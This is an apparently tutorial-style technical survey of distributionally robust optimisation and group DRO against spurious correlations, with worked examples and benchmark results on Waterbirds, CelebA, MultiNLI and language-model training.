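A small ball acts as a regulariser, because training then minimises the average loss plus a mild penalty for uneven losses. For a small enough radius $\rho$, the worst-case loss over the $\chi^2$ ball is the mean loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the losses. With $\rho = 0.02$, the worst-case loss for the five examples is 0.97.

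In theory, $\alpha$ should be the share of the smallest group that matters, but this can be too cautious in practice. The smallest group that Zhai and colleagues defined on CelebA made up about 0.8% of the data, but every method they tried reached its best worst-group accuracy at a much larger $\alpha$, such as 10% for CVaR. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the guarantee no longer covers the smallest group.

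### Loss-based sets and wrong labels

The worst-case distribution in a divergence ball puts more weight on examples with high losses, including mislabelled ones. If 5% of the labels are wrong and $\alpha$ is 1%, a classifier that always predicts the true label disagrees with 5% of the recorded labels, so its error rate on its worst 1% of examples is 100%. A classifier that is always wrong has the same error rate. Smoother losses distinguish the two classifiers, but training still concentrates on the mislabelled examples.

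Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and $\chi^2$ training were unstable and did worse than ERM. They then removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples that ERM models fitted worst, and both methods became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM got slightly worse and both robust methods got much worse.

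Their remedy, DORO, discards a small share of the highest losses in each batch before applying the robust objective to the rest. These are the worst-group accuracies, including results on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments:

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

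The methods needed no group labels for training, but the researchers used such labels to choose the final models. Discarding high-loss examples also risks discarding the rare examples that robust training is supposed to help. In one experiment on CelebA, discarding 0.5% of the training images, or about 800, worked best, and only 1,387 images in the training set show blond men.

Some evidence is more favourable to loss-based weighting. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) flipped 10% and 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and found that giving more weight to high-loss examples still worked better than giving it to random ones. The paper's explanation is that mislabelled examples have erratic losses during training, while examples from under-represented groups have consistently high ones. But CIFAR-10 has no marked minority groups, so this is only indirect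 evidence about worst-group accuracy.

### Wasserstein balls

Reweighting cannot produce an input absent from the training data. If every waterbird in the training set is a duck, no distribution in a divergence ball includes gulls. A Wasserstein ball can contain distributions that do, because it allows the inputs themselves to move. Its radius $\varepsilon$ limits the average distance that probability has to travel to turn the training distribution into the new one.

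For a linear model $w \cdot x$ with absolute error as the loss, the worst case has a simple form. Moving an input by a distance $d$ changes the prediction by at most $\|w\|d$, so it increases the error by at most that much, and moving it in the least favourable direction achieves this. With an average distance of $\varepsilon$ to spend,

$$\sup_{Q}\, \mathbb{E}_Q|y - w \cdot x| = \mathbb{E}_P|y - w \cdot x| + \varepsilon\|w\|$$

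The robust objective is ordinary training plus a penalty on large weights. Kuhn and colleagues say that many popular regularisers can be interpreted this way.

Such a penalty does not necessarily discourage spurious features. In the two-environment regression, the causal rule has weights $(1, 0)$, with a norm of 1, and the pooled rule has weights $(1/16, 15/16)$, with a norm of 0.94. The pooled rule has both a lower average error and a lower penalty, so it beats the causal rule at every radius.

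If the ball allows only $X_2$ to move, the penalty becomes $\varepsilon|b|$, where $b$ is the weight on $X_2$, and the best rule is exactly the causal one once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 3.05. But choosing this ball requires already knowing that $X_2$ is the variable to distrust.

The radius is also hard to set. Statisticians often choose one that shrinks as the sample grows, and Kuhn and colleagues note that the problem then eventually reduces to ordinary training on the true distribution. A shrinking radius is sensible if the only worry is that the sample is unrepresentative of its own source. It doesn't suit a move to a different hospital, because collecting more scans from the old hospital doesn't make the two hospitals' distributions any more similar.

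If the ball has the wrong shape, it may need a large radius to include the true distribution. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that such a large ball also includes many implausible distributions, which leads to over-cautious decisions. The paper uses diagnostic information to shift the set instead of enlarging it. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization*, divide the input space into regions and limit movement within each region, which rules out distributions that concentrate almost all the movement in one region. In their simulations, this could give better decisions than an ordinary Wasserstein ball.

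The exact reformulations usually assume a convex objective, which neural networks generally lack. Researchers therefore often approximate the worst case by perturbing each training example in the direction that most increases its loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) argues that this can be too conservative, and instead builds the set of distributions with a generative diffusion model so that the worst cases look realistic.

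*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* observes that small balls of either kind miss large changes in group proportions. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. Reaching a target that contains only these images requires shifting 98.8% of the probability, and a divergence ball large enough to allow that also allows almost any other reweighting.

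### Mixtures of known groups

Someone who knows the groups can define the set directly as all their mixtures, $\sum_g q_g P_g$, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. This is the set in group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues. The worst mixture is always the single group with the highest loss, so the objective becomes

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

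The set covers any change in group proportions and has no radius to tune. Its size depends on the list of groups. A list based on birds and backgrounds offers no specific protection against a new type of camera.

One difficult group can also dominate training. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, give the example of data from bad cameras, where the loss is high whatever the model does. Minimising the highest loss then amounts to minimising the loss on that data alone, and a small improvement there can greatly increase the loss on other groups. One solution is to subtract a baseline $r_g$ from each group's loss before taking the maximum.

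For each group, Słowik and Bottou suggest using the lowest loss that the same kind of model can reach when trained for that group alone. If even those losses are unacceptable, DRO won't help, because a single model for all groups cannot do better on any of them. The practitioner needs better data or a different model.

Group DRO is also sensitive to wrong labels. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, report that its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 72.9% when 10% of the training labels were wrong, and to 52.2% at 30%. If the groups are defined by the recorded labels, the difference in group sizes may explain much of this drop. Flipping 10% of the labels adds about 350 mislabelled landbirds to the waterbirds on land, originally the smallest group, while only about 50 real ones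 keep their label. Nearly nine tenths of that group is then mislabelled.

Their own method weights training images by their features instead of their losses. It compares the images in each class with a reference set made up mainly of correctly labelled images from the rare groups, and gives a low weight to images far from that set. A landbird labelled "waterbird" looks unlike the reference waterbirds, so it gets a low weight. Worst-group accuracy was 90.9% with the original labels and 85.3% with 30% of the labels wrong. The method needs no group labels on the training images, but it needs a validation set with correct class and group labels.

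The groups can change during training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by how often a language model currently solves them, so a problem can move to another group as the model improves.

### Sets that combine groups and balls

Using group mixtures assumes that each group has the same distribution in the target data as in training, which is doubtful for a group with 56 examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) therefore lets each group's distribution shift within a Wasserstein ball and allows any mixture of the shifted groups. It measures distance in the network's last layer of features, not in pixels, and doesn't allow the label to change.

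The radius for a group with $n_g$ examples is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so on Waterbirds the radius for the 56 waterbirds on land is 7.9 times as large as that for the 3,498 landbirds on land. At each training step, the algorithm moves an example's features within this radius to increase the loss, gives more weight to groups with high losses, and then updates the model. This procedure minimises an upper bound on the true worst case.

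To test the method, they changed the smallest group between training and testing. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Change in the smallest group | Group DRO | Hierarchical set |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST: upright digits, then rotated by 90° | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds: waterfowl, then seabirds | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA: blond men without glasses, then with glasses | 59.8% | 72.1% |

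On the original datasets, the gains were at most 1.1 percentage points. The extra protection does little harm, but it matters mainly when a group changes. The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are well above the variation between runs, but the gain on Colored MNIST is smaller than that variation, which was 8 points for group DRO. The researchers also designed these changes to expose the weakness that their method addresses.

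Jian and Yang extend the idea to language models in *TPO* (2026). Developers often train these models on pairs of answers in which an annotator has marked the preferred one. TPO allows for changes in the mixture of groups, the prompts within each group and the preferences, with a separate radius for each.

For preference data, the radius is the share of labels that might be reversed. Standard training always rewards more confidence, but allowing for 5% reversed labels limits the model's ideal confidence in any preference to 95%, which helps keep the model from fitting wrong labels.

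In tests on a small Qwen model, TPO raised worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 79.9% when prompts, group proportions and preferences all changed together. The component that perturbs prompts produced most of this gain, reaching 79.7% by itself. It also gave higher accuracy than the group component when only group proportions changed (80.4% against 76.8%), and than the preference component when only preferences changed (83.0% against 80.0%). So a component designed for one kind of shift is not necessarily the best protection against it, and part of the benefit may be ordinary regularisation.

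### Worst-case training as weighted averaging

When the set consists of the training environments and their mixtures, Arjovsky and colleagues show that worst-case training is closely related to ERM with different weights. Suppose that $f^*$ minimises

$$\max_e \big(R_e(f) - r_e\big)$$

where $R_e$ is the risk in training environment $e$ and $r_e$ is its baseline. Then there are non-negative weights $\lambda_e$ for which $f^*$ is a stationary point of $\sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f)$, meaning that the gradient of this weighted average is zero at $f^*$. The proof has four steps:

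1. Introduce a number $M$ and rewrite the problem as minimising $M$ subject to $R_e(f) - r_e \leq M$ for every environment. At the solution, $M$ is the highest of the adjusted risks.
2. Attach a multiplier $\lambda_e \geq 0$ to each constraint and form the Lagrangian $M + \sum_e \lambda_e\big(R_e(f) - r_e - M\big)$. If the risks are differentiable and the constraints meet a standard regularity condition, there are multipliers for which its derivatives are zero at the solution.
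3. The derivative with respect to $M$ is $1 - \sum_e \lambda_e$. Setting it to zero shows that the weights sum to one.
4. The derivative with respect to the model is $\sum_e \lambda_e \nabla R_e(f^*)$, because the baselines are constants and drop out. Setting this to zero gives the result.

Intuitively, if no such weights existed, some small change to the model would reduce the risk in all the worst environments at once, so $f^*$ could not be the solution. Environments whose risk is below the maximum get a weight of zero.

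If the risks are convex, as in least squares, a stationary point of the weighted average is also its minimum, but for neural networks it may not be. Słowik and Bottou describe two risks, one rising and one falling, whose curves both bend downwards where they cross. The larger of the two risks is smallest at the crossing, but their weighted average has a local maximum there. Słowik and Bottou think such cases are unlikely in large networks, where training rarely encounters strong downward curvature.

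They also prove a converse, that any local minimum of a weighted average solves the worst-case problem locally if each baseline equals the risk at that minimum. Choosing baselines is therefore nearly the same decision as choosing weights. They think baselines are easier to discuss, because baselines express how large a difference in performance between groups is acceptable.

### The worst-case solution of the regression example

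In the two-environment regression, the rule $aX_1 + bX_2$ has the risk

$$R_s(a, b) = s\left[(1 - a - b)^2 + (1 - b)^2\right] + b^2$$

This never decreases as $s$ grows, so without baselines the environment with $s = 20$ is always the worst case. Worst-case training therefore returns the least-squares solution for that noisier environment alone, which puts a weight of 20/21 on $X_2$. ERM puts a weight of 15/16 on it, so robust training relies slightly more on the spurious variable.

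Baselines cannot change this much. By the proposition, the solution minimises a weighted average of the two risks. Since $R_s$ is linear in $s$, that average is the risk at some $\bar{s}$ between 10 and 20, and the weight on $X_2$ is $\bar{s}/(\bar{s}+1)$. Whatever the baselines, it lies between 10/11 and 20/21. The last column shows the mean squared error if $X_2$ becomes independent noise of variance 31 and $s = 15$:

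| Training objective | Weight on $X_2$ | Error when $X_2$ becomes noise |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, no baselines | 0.952 | 56.7 |
| ERM | 0.938 | 55.4 |
| Worst case, baseline is the lowest possible risk | 0.934 | 55.1 |
| Worst case, baseline is the variance of $Y$ | 0.909 | 53.0 |
| Causal rule | 0 | 15 |

$X_2$ is an excellent predictor in every training environment, so no way of weighting them reveals the problem. Adding the third environment considered earlier, where $s = 15$ and $X_2$ is independent noise of variance 31, lowers the worst-case weight on $X_2$ to 0.13, compared with 0.41 for ERM. The highest error across the three environments is 15.5 for the worst-case rule, 21.4 for ERM and 20 for the causal rule, so using $X_2$ a little still reduces the worst-case error. Protection against arbitrary changes to $X_2$ would require a set of distributions that includes those changes.

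### What protection against mixtures is worth

Worst-case training over environments or groups protects against mixtures of those in the training data. If the target distribution is such a mixture, the model's expected loss on it cannot exceed its highest expected loss on any component. This holds for any proportions, so training does not require knowing them in advance.

The benefit of the worst-case rule depends on how much the components differ. They differ little in the original regression, where the rule guarantees an error of at most 0.952 for any mixture of the two environments, compared with 0.957 for ERM.

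Słowik and Bottou give a contrasting example, in which one linear classifier must serve two groups that need different boundaries. ERM classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while DRO classifies 83% and 82% correctly. If the target mixture is unknown, DRO raises the guaranteed accuracy from 58% to 82%. But if the majority makes up 90% of the target, ERM is 93% accurate overall and DRO is 83% accurate. DRO has higher overall accuracy only if the majority makes up less than about 63% of the target. Someone who cares about the minority for its own sake may still prefer DRO when the majority's share is larger.

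## Training on the worst-performing group

Group DRO minimises the highest loss of any group, but nobody knows in advance which group that will be, and it can change as the model improves. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group $g$ a weight $q_g$ and update the weights along with the model. The $m$ weights start out equal and always sum to one. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Choose one of the $m$ groups at random, with equal probabilities, and draw a training example $(x, y)$ from it.
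2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

Each group is equally likely to be selected in the first step, so its influence depends on its losses rather than its size.

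### One update with numbers

In a simplified version of Waterbirds, a linear classifier uses two features. The bird feature is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and the background feature is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. The classifier currently has a weight of 0.5 on the bird feature and 1.0 on the background feature. The four group weights are each 0.25, and the step sizes are $\eta_q = 0.5$ and $\eta_\theta = 1$.

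Suppose the algorithm samples an image of a waterbird on land. The score is $0.5 - 1.0 = -0.5$, so the classifier labels it a landbird, and the logistic loss is $\ln(1 + e^{0.5}) = 0.974$. The group's weight becomes $0.25 \times e^{0.487} = 0.407$. The four weights now sum to 1.157, and dividing by that sum gives 0.352 for waterbirds on land and 0.216 for each of the other groups.

The classifier gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.622, which is also the size of the gradient for each feature. The last step therefore changes each weight by $0.352 \times 0.622 = 0.219$, raising the weight on the bird to 0.72 and lowering the weight on the background to 0.78. The score for this image is now $-0.06$, so the classifier still gets it wrong, but only narrowly.

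If the algorithm had drawn a waterbird on water, the loss would have been 0.20 and the group's weight would have risen to 0.27. Such differences add up, because a group's weight is proportional to $e^{\eta_q L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the sum of its losses so far. With a smaller $\eta_q$ of 0.01, if two groups are each drawn 200 times and one group's loss averages 0.5 higher, that group ends up with 2.7 times the weight of the other.

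Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked out the group with the worst average loss at every iteration, was unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data. They also proved that, for convex losses, the expected gap between the algorithm's worst-group loss and the lowest possible worst-group loss is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Neural network losses are not convex, so the theorem does not cover the experiments below.

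### Why it made little difference at first

With standard settings, group DRO was no better than ERM on CelebA. Both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. These are the worst-group accuracies of all the models, in training and on the test set:

| Regularisation | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
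| Standard | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

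The first three rows show the problem. When a network fits every training example, its average training loss and highest group training loss are both close to zero. ERM therefore already solves the group DRO problem on the training set, and the poor results come from the gap between training and test loss, which is much larger for the rare groups. Fixed weights have less effect in large networks for much the same reason.

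Waterbirds is a partial exception. Group DRO was 17 points better there under standard settings, far more than sampling error would explain, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in those settings. Perhaps the group weights matter early in training, before the losses vanish, and some of that effect persists.

### Penalties, early stopping and group size

Group DRO began to work once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting every training example. They raised the L2 penalty from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. In separate experiments, they kept the usual penalty and trained the image networks for one epoch, instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. For MultiNLI, they trained BERT for 3 epochs instead of 20, because a larger penalty did not help.

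Without group DRO, the strong penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%. A model that can't fit every example has to make some errors, and under ERM, errors in a small group add little to the loss. The 56 waterbirds on land have only 1.2% of the weight in the average loss. Under group DRO the same errors would dominate the objective, so the model makes them elsewhere. With early stopping, this lowered average accuracy by one to three points.

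Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group in Waterbirds was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. A model with equal training losses would therefore still do worse on the rare birds. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues add a term for group size to each training loss:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \left\{ \hat{R}_g(f) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

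Here $\hat{R}_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant that the practitioner tunes. With $C = 2$, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. If the two groups are tied for the worst loss after the term is added, the training loss must be 0.23 lower on waterbirds on land than on landbirds on land. The term has the same role as the baselines of Słowik and Bottou, with the sign reversed. Adding it to the ERM objective would not affect training, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

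The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA the gain was only 1.1 points, because accuracy there dropped by similar amounts in every group. When the constant was too large ($C = 4$ on Waterbirds), the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

### Group DRO against fixed weights

Upweighting is the obvious rival, since it also makes rare groups count for more. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with a version of it that samples every group equally often but keeps the weights fixed. They tuned the penalty and the stopping time for each method. Standard deviations for worst-group accuracy are in brackets:

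| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

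On the two image datasets, upweighting accounts for most of group DRO's improvement over ERM (24 of 28 points on Waterbirds and 36 of 41 on CelebA). Group DRO's remaining lead over upweighting is about twice its standard error on Waterbirds and one and a half times on CelebA, so I would not rely on it heavily.

On MultiNLI, by contrast, upweighting did slightly worse than ERM, and group DRO did 13 points better than upweighting. Sagawa and colleagues suggest this is because fixed weights overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can correct this during training, because a group loses weight relative to the others once its loss falls below theirs.

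If each group's loss is convex, minimising a weighted average of these losses would do as well as group DRO, given the right fixed weights. But those weights depend on the solution, so finding them is as hard as running group DRO.

These results date from 2019, and the networks are small by current standards, but group DRO has remained competitive on the same image benchmarks. When Jo and colleagues compared it with their own hierarchical method and others, its worst-group accuracy was 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA. The best results were 90.8% on Waterbirds, from their own method, and 91.0% on CelebA, from the method of Deng and colleagues, which starts with a small group-balanced set and adds the other examples in stages.

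There may be little left to gain on Waterbirds. Three landbird species in the dataset are mislabelled as waterbirds, and group DRO reached 94.1% after Jo and colleagues corrected the labels. Their work was motivated by a more serious limitation, which is that group DRO can do much worse when a small group itself changes, as with the blond men in glasses.

### Throwing away most of the majority

A simpler way to balance the groups is to randomly discard examples from the larger ones until every group is the size of the smallest, then train by ERM. In their study of model size, Sagawa and colleagues found that this worked surprisingly well in overparameterised networks, although it kept only 5,548 of CelebA's 162,770 training images (3.4%), or 1,387 from each of the four groups.

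| CelebA model | Training data | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, reweighted | All | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large network, subsampled | 3.4% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Reweighting failed in the large networks, where worst-group error exceeded 60%. With subsampling, larger networks did better than smaller ones, both on the worst group and on average.

The memorisation argument may explain this. In the synthetic dataset, a model that relies on the core feature has to memorise about 480 examples, while one that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise 300. If the four groups were balanced, the model using the core feature would have to memorise only about 95, and the model using the spurious feature would still have to memorise 300.

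Like group DRO, subsampling needs group labels for the training set, but it has no group weights to update and makes each epoch much shorter. However, it discards information by leaving out training examples. With the largest network, ERM on the full CelebA training set had an average error of 4.6%, less than half that of either model in the table. A practitioner who cares about both average and worst-group error may prefer group DRO, whose average error on CelebA was about 7%, though with a different network.

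### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, is another option that needs little extra computation. It trains a network with ERM, freezes the representation and refits only the last layer on a set with equal numbers of examples from every group. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, a balanced set a quarter of the size of the training set was enough to match methods such as group DRO in the original experiments.

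If this works, the network must already have computed the core feature, because the last layer can only combine the features it receives. Reweighting a background feature cannot identify a bird. ERM's error would then come mostly from how the last layer weighted the features, not from which features the network learned.

The comparison by Jo and colleagues suggests that retraining the whole network is unnecessary for Waterbirds. A version of DFR that takes its balanced data from the training set had a worst-group accuracy of 90.2%, against 62.6% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. Its average accuracy was 97.0%, more than four points higher than group DRO's.

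The case is weaker on the other datasets. DFR reached 80.7% on CelebA and 59.8% on Colored MNIST, compared with 89.3% and 73.1% for group DRO. ERM's representation may have lost part of the core feature, as one would expect if the spurious feature leaves little gradient for learning it. But a balanced set can also be too small to fit the last layer well, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

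Networks for Waterbirds are usually pretrained on a large collection of other photographs, so they may already recognise birds before training on Waterbirds begins. If so, the success of DFR is weak evidence of what ERM would learn from scratch.

The choice of examples for the balanced set also matters. If the network has memorised them, their loss is already close to zero, so refitting corrects almost nothing. Group DRO has the same problem under standard settings. The recommended practice for this method is to hold out examples for the last layer before training begins.

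### When nobody has labelled the groups

All of these methods require a group label for each training example, though approximate labels may be good enough. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment, replacing the gender label with whether the person wore lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and an oval face. Group DRO over all 64 combinations of these five attributes and hair colour reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the true groups and 37.8% for ERM.

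If there is no such substitute, one can look for the rare groups among a first model's mistakes. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a deliberately weak network, then trains a second network with more weight on the training examples the first misclassified. The weak network should have learned the background rather than the bird, so its errors should be mostly waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

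The first network has to be weak, because one that fits the whole training set makes no errors to collect. Its errors also have to fall mostly on images from the minority. About 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images have a mismatched background. If the first network misclassifies exactly those, a weight of 19 balances them against the rest. If it also misclassifies 100 ordinary images, the weight has to be about 32. If it misclassifies more than 240 ordinary images, no weight is large enough, because any extra weight adds more to the majority than to the minority. Mislabelled images are especially likely to cause this problem, because even a good first network would disagree with their labels.

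Other methods infer the groups and then apply a robust method, often group DRO itself. SSA learns to predict the groups from a small group-labelled set, and GIC looks for spurious features by comparing the training data with a reference dataset. These are the worst-group accuracies that Jo and colleagues report:

| Method | Group labels on the training set | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
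| ERM | No | 3.4% | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| JTT | No | 67.3% | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| GIC | No | 72.2% | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| SSA | No | 71.1% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 73.1% | 90.6% | 89.3% |

On CelebA, GIC and SSA match group DRO without any group labels on the training images. In general, though, it is impossible to do without group labels, as a small example shows.

Suppose that an image's shape and colour each agree with its label 90% of the time, independently of each other once the label is known. If the colour is spurious, the groups are combinations of label and colour, and a classifier that follows the shape has a worst-group accuracy of 90%. If the shape is spurious instead, the groups are combinations of label and shape, and the same classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, because one group consists entirely of images whose shape is misleading. These accuracies are reversed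 for a classifier that follows the colour.

The images and labels have the same distribution in both worlds. Any algorithm that sees only images and labels, however much data it has, therefore produces the same classifier in both worlds and cannot be right in both. Tossing a coin whenever shape and colour disagree gives 45% in both worlds.

So a method for unknown groups has to add an assumption that distinguishes the spurious feature from the core one. JTT assumes that the weak network learns the spurious feature first. That is plausible for backgrounds and colours, given the evidence on simplicity bias, but it fails if the core feature is easier to learn. JTT would then give more weight to the examples where the core feature is least useful.

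### The group labels that remain

Most of the successful methods also break the tie less visibly, by using group labels to choose the final model. Jo and colleagues, like Sagawa and colleagues before them, chose settings and stopping times by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The "No" in the table therefore applies only to the training set.

These validation sets are fairly large. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues set aside 20% of the original training photographs, or about 1,200 images. The official CelebA validation set has 19,867 images. For MultiNLI, they split the data 50–20–30 between training, validation and test, which gave about 82,000 validation examples.

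The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, so it contains roughly 130 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Someone with these labelled counterexamples could use them to refit the last layer. A fair test of a method for unknown groups would compare it with this use of the same labels as well as with ERM.

Choosing between two very different models takes far fewer labels than choosing between two similar ones. In the example with shapes and colours, a handful of labelled images from the rare groups would be enough to tell whether a classifier scores 90% or 0% on them. But telling 88% from 91% on a group of 130 images is close to hopeless, because each figure has a standard error of almost three points.

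### Correcting a network with eight counterexamples

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examines what happens with much less data. In eight of its nine experiments, the rare groups had only 8 training images each. The researchers first trained a biased network from scratch, then tried to repair it with five methods.

Besides group DRO and DFR, they tested three methods that use explanations of the network's behaviour. P-ClArC finds the direction in the representation that corresponds to the spurious feature and projects it out. RR-ClArC leaves the representation alone but fine-tunes the network with a penalty for sensitivity along that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) takes the image edits that flip the network's prediction and adds to the training set those that leave the true class unchanged. These are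 the test accuracies averaged over the nine experiments, with true group labels for every method that needs them:

| Method | Mean of the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD did best on both measures, and it needs no group labels. However, a network trained on balanced data again judged the edits, which is close to already having the answer. One of the researchers had also helped to develop CFKD. On one version of the cancer task, CFKD's worst-group accuracy was only 36.2%, compared with 42.1% for the uncorrected network and 75.6% for group DRO.

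The two older methods were at a disadvantage. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it was applied to one that, in most of the experiments, already classified every training image correctly. DFR had no held-out data, so it refitted the last layer on 32 images that the network had usually memorised. DFR did much better on the ovarian follicles, where each group supplied 93 images. It raised worst-group accuracy there from 48.1% to 70.8%, the highest of any method, though its lead over most of the others amounts to about one test image.

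Many of the individual figures are hard to trust because they come from models selected by their accuracy on validation sets with two images per rare group. On one version of the "smiling" task, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with labels from the clustering method SpRAy, although four fifths of the images that SpRAy assigned to one rare group did not belong there. Wrong labels are unlikely to work better than correct ones, so chance in model selection is the more likely explanation. With this little data, collecting another fifty counterexamples would probably help more than choosing a different method.

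### Language models

Recent work applies the same algorithm to training language models, mostly with groups defined differently. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by difficulty. It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from how each attempt compares with the average. One variant, Prompt-GDRO, gives more weight to difficulty levels with a high average loss. The other, Rollout-GDRO, leaves the weights unchanged and moves attempts from easy problems to hard ones, keeping the average number of attempts per problem fixed.

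The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 problems and measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in eight attempts. These are the relative gains over GRPO, so 10% would mean a rise from 50% to 55%:

| Model size | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| 4 billion | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| 8 billion | 9.0% | 9.2% |

The gains are consistent, but they concern hard problems and not spurious features. A model could exploit the same superficial cue at every level of difficulty. A larger weight also does little for a problem if every attempt at it fails, because no attempt is then better than the average and the problem provides almost no learning signal.

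Spurious features arise in this kind of training. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer questions using a search engine and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and half were mathematical. When every factual question carried a tag that looked like an entry in a web index, the model learned to associate the tag with searching. It then searched the web on 40.1% of school maths problems with the tag and on 0.9% of the same problems without it.

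Worst-group accuracy would hardly have revealed this, because the model solved 83.0% of the problems with the tag and 84.4% without it. It could ignore a useless search result and still get the answer right, so group DRO on the final answers would have had little to correct. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary reduced searches to 0.2% with or without the tag, and accuracy on the tagged problems was 92.8%.

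The model formed the habit only for a tool it had learned to use well. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematical ones. Putting programming tags on the mathematical questions had little effect on how often the model used Python elsewhere. The tag's meaning also mattered, since a programming tag on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

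Reward models can learn spurious features from preference data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) gives an example in which the reward model has to pick the odd one out of five foods. In the training data, four of the five always come from one category, such as fruit, so picking whichever food is not a fruit always works. On other categories, the trained model often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. Domain adaptation with unlabelled examples from the new category corrected the error.

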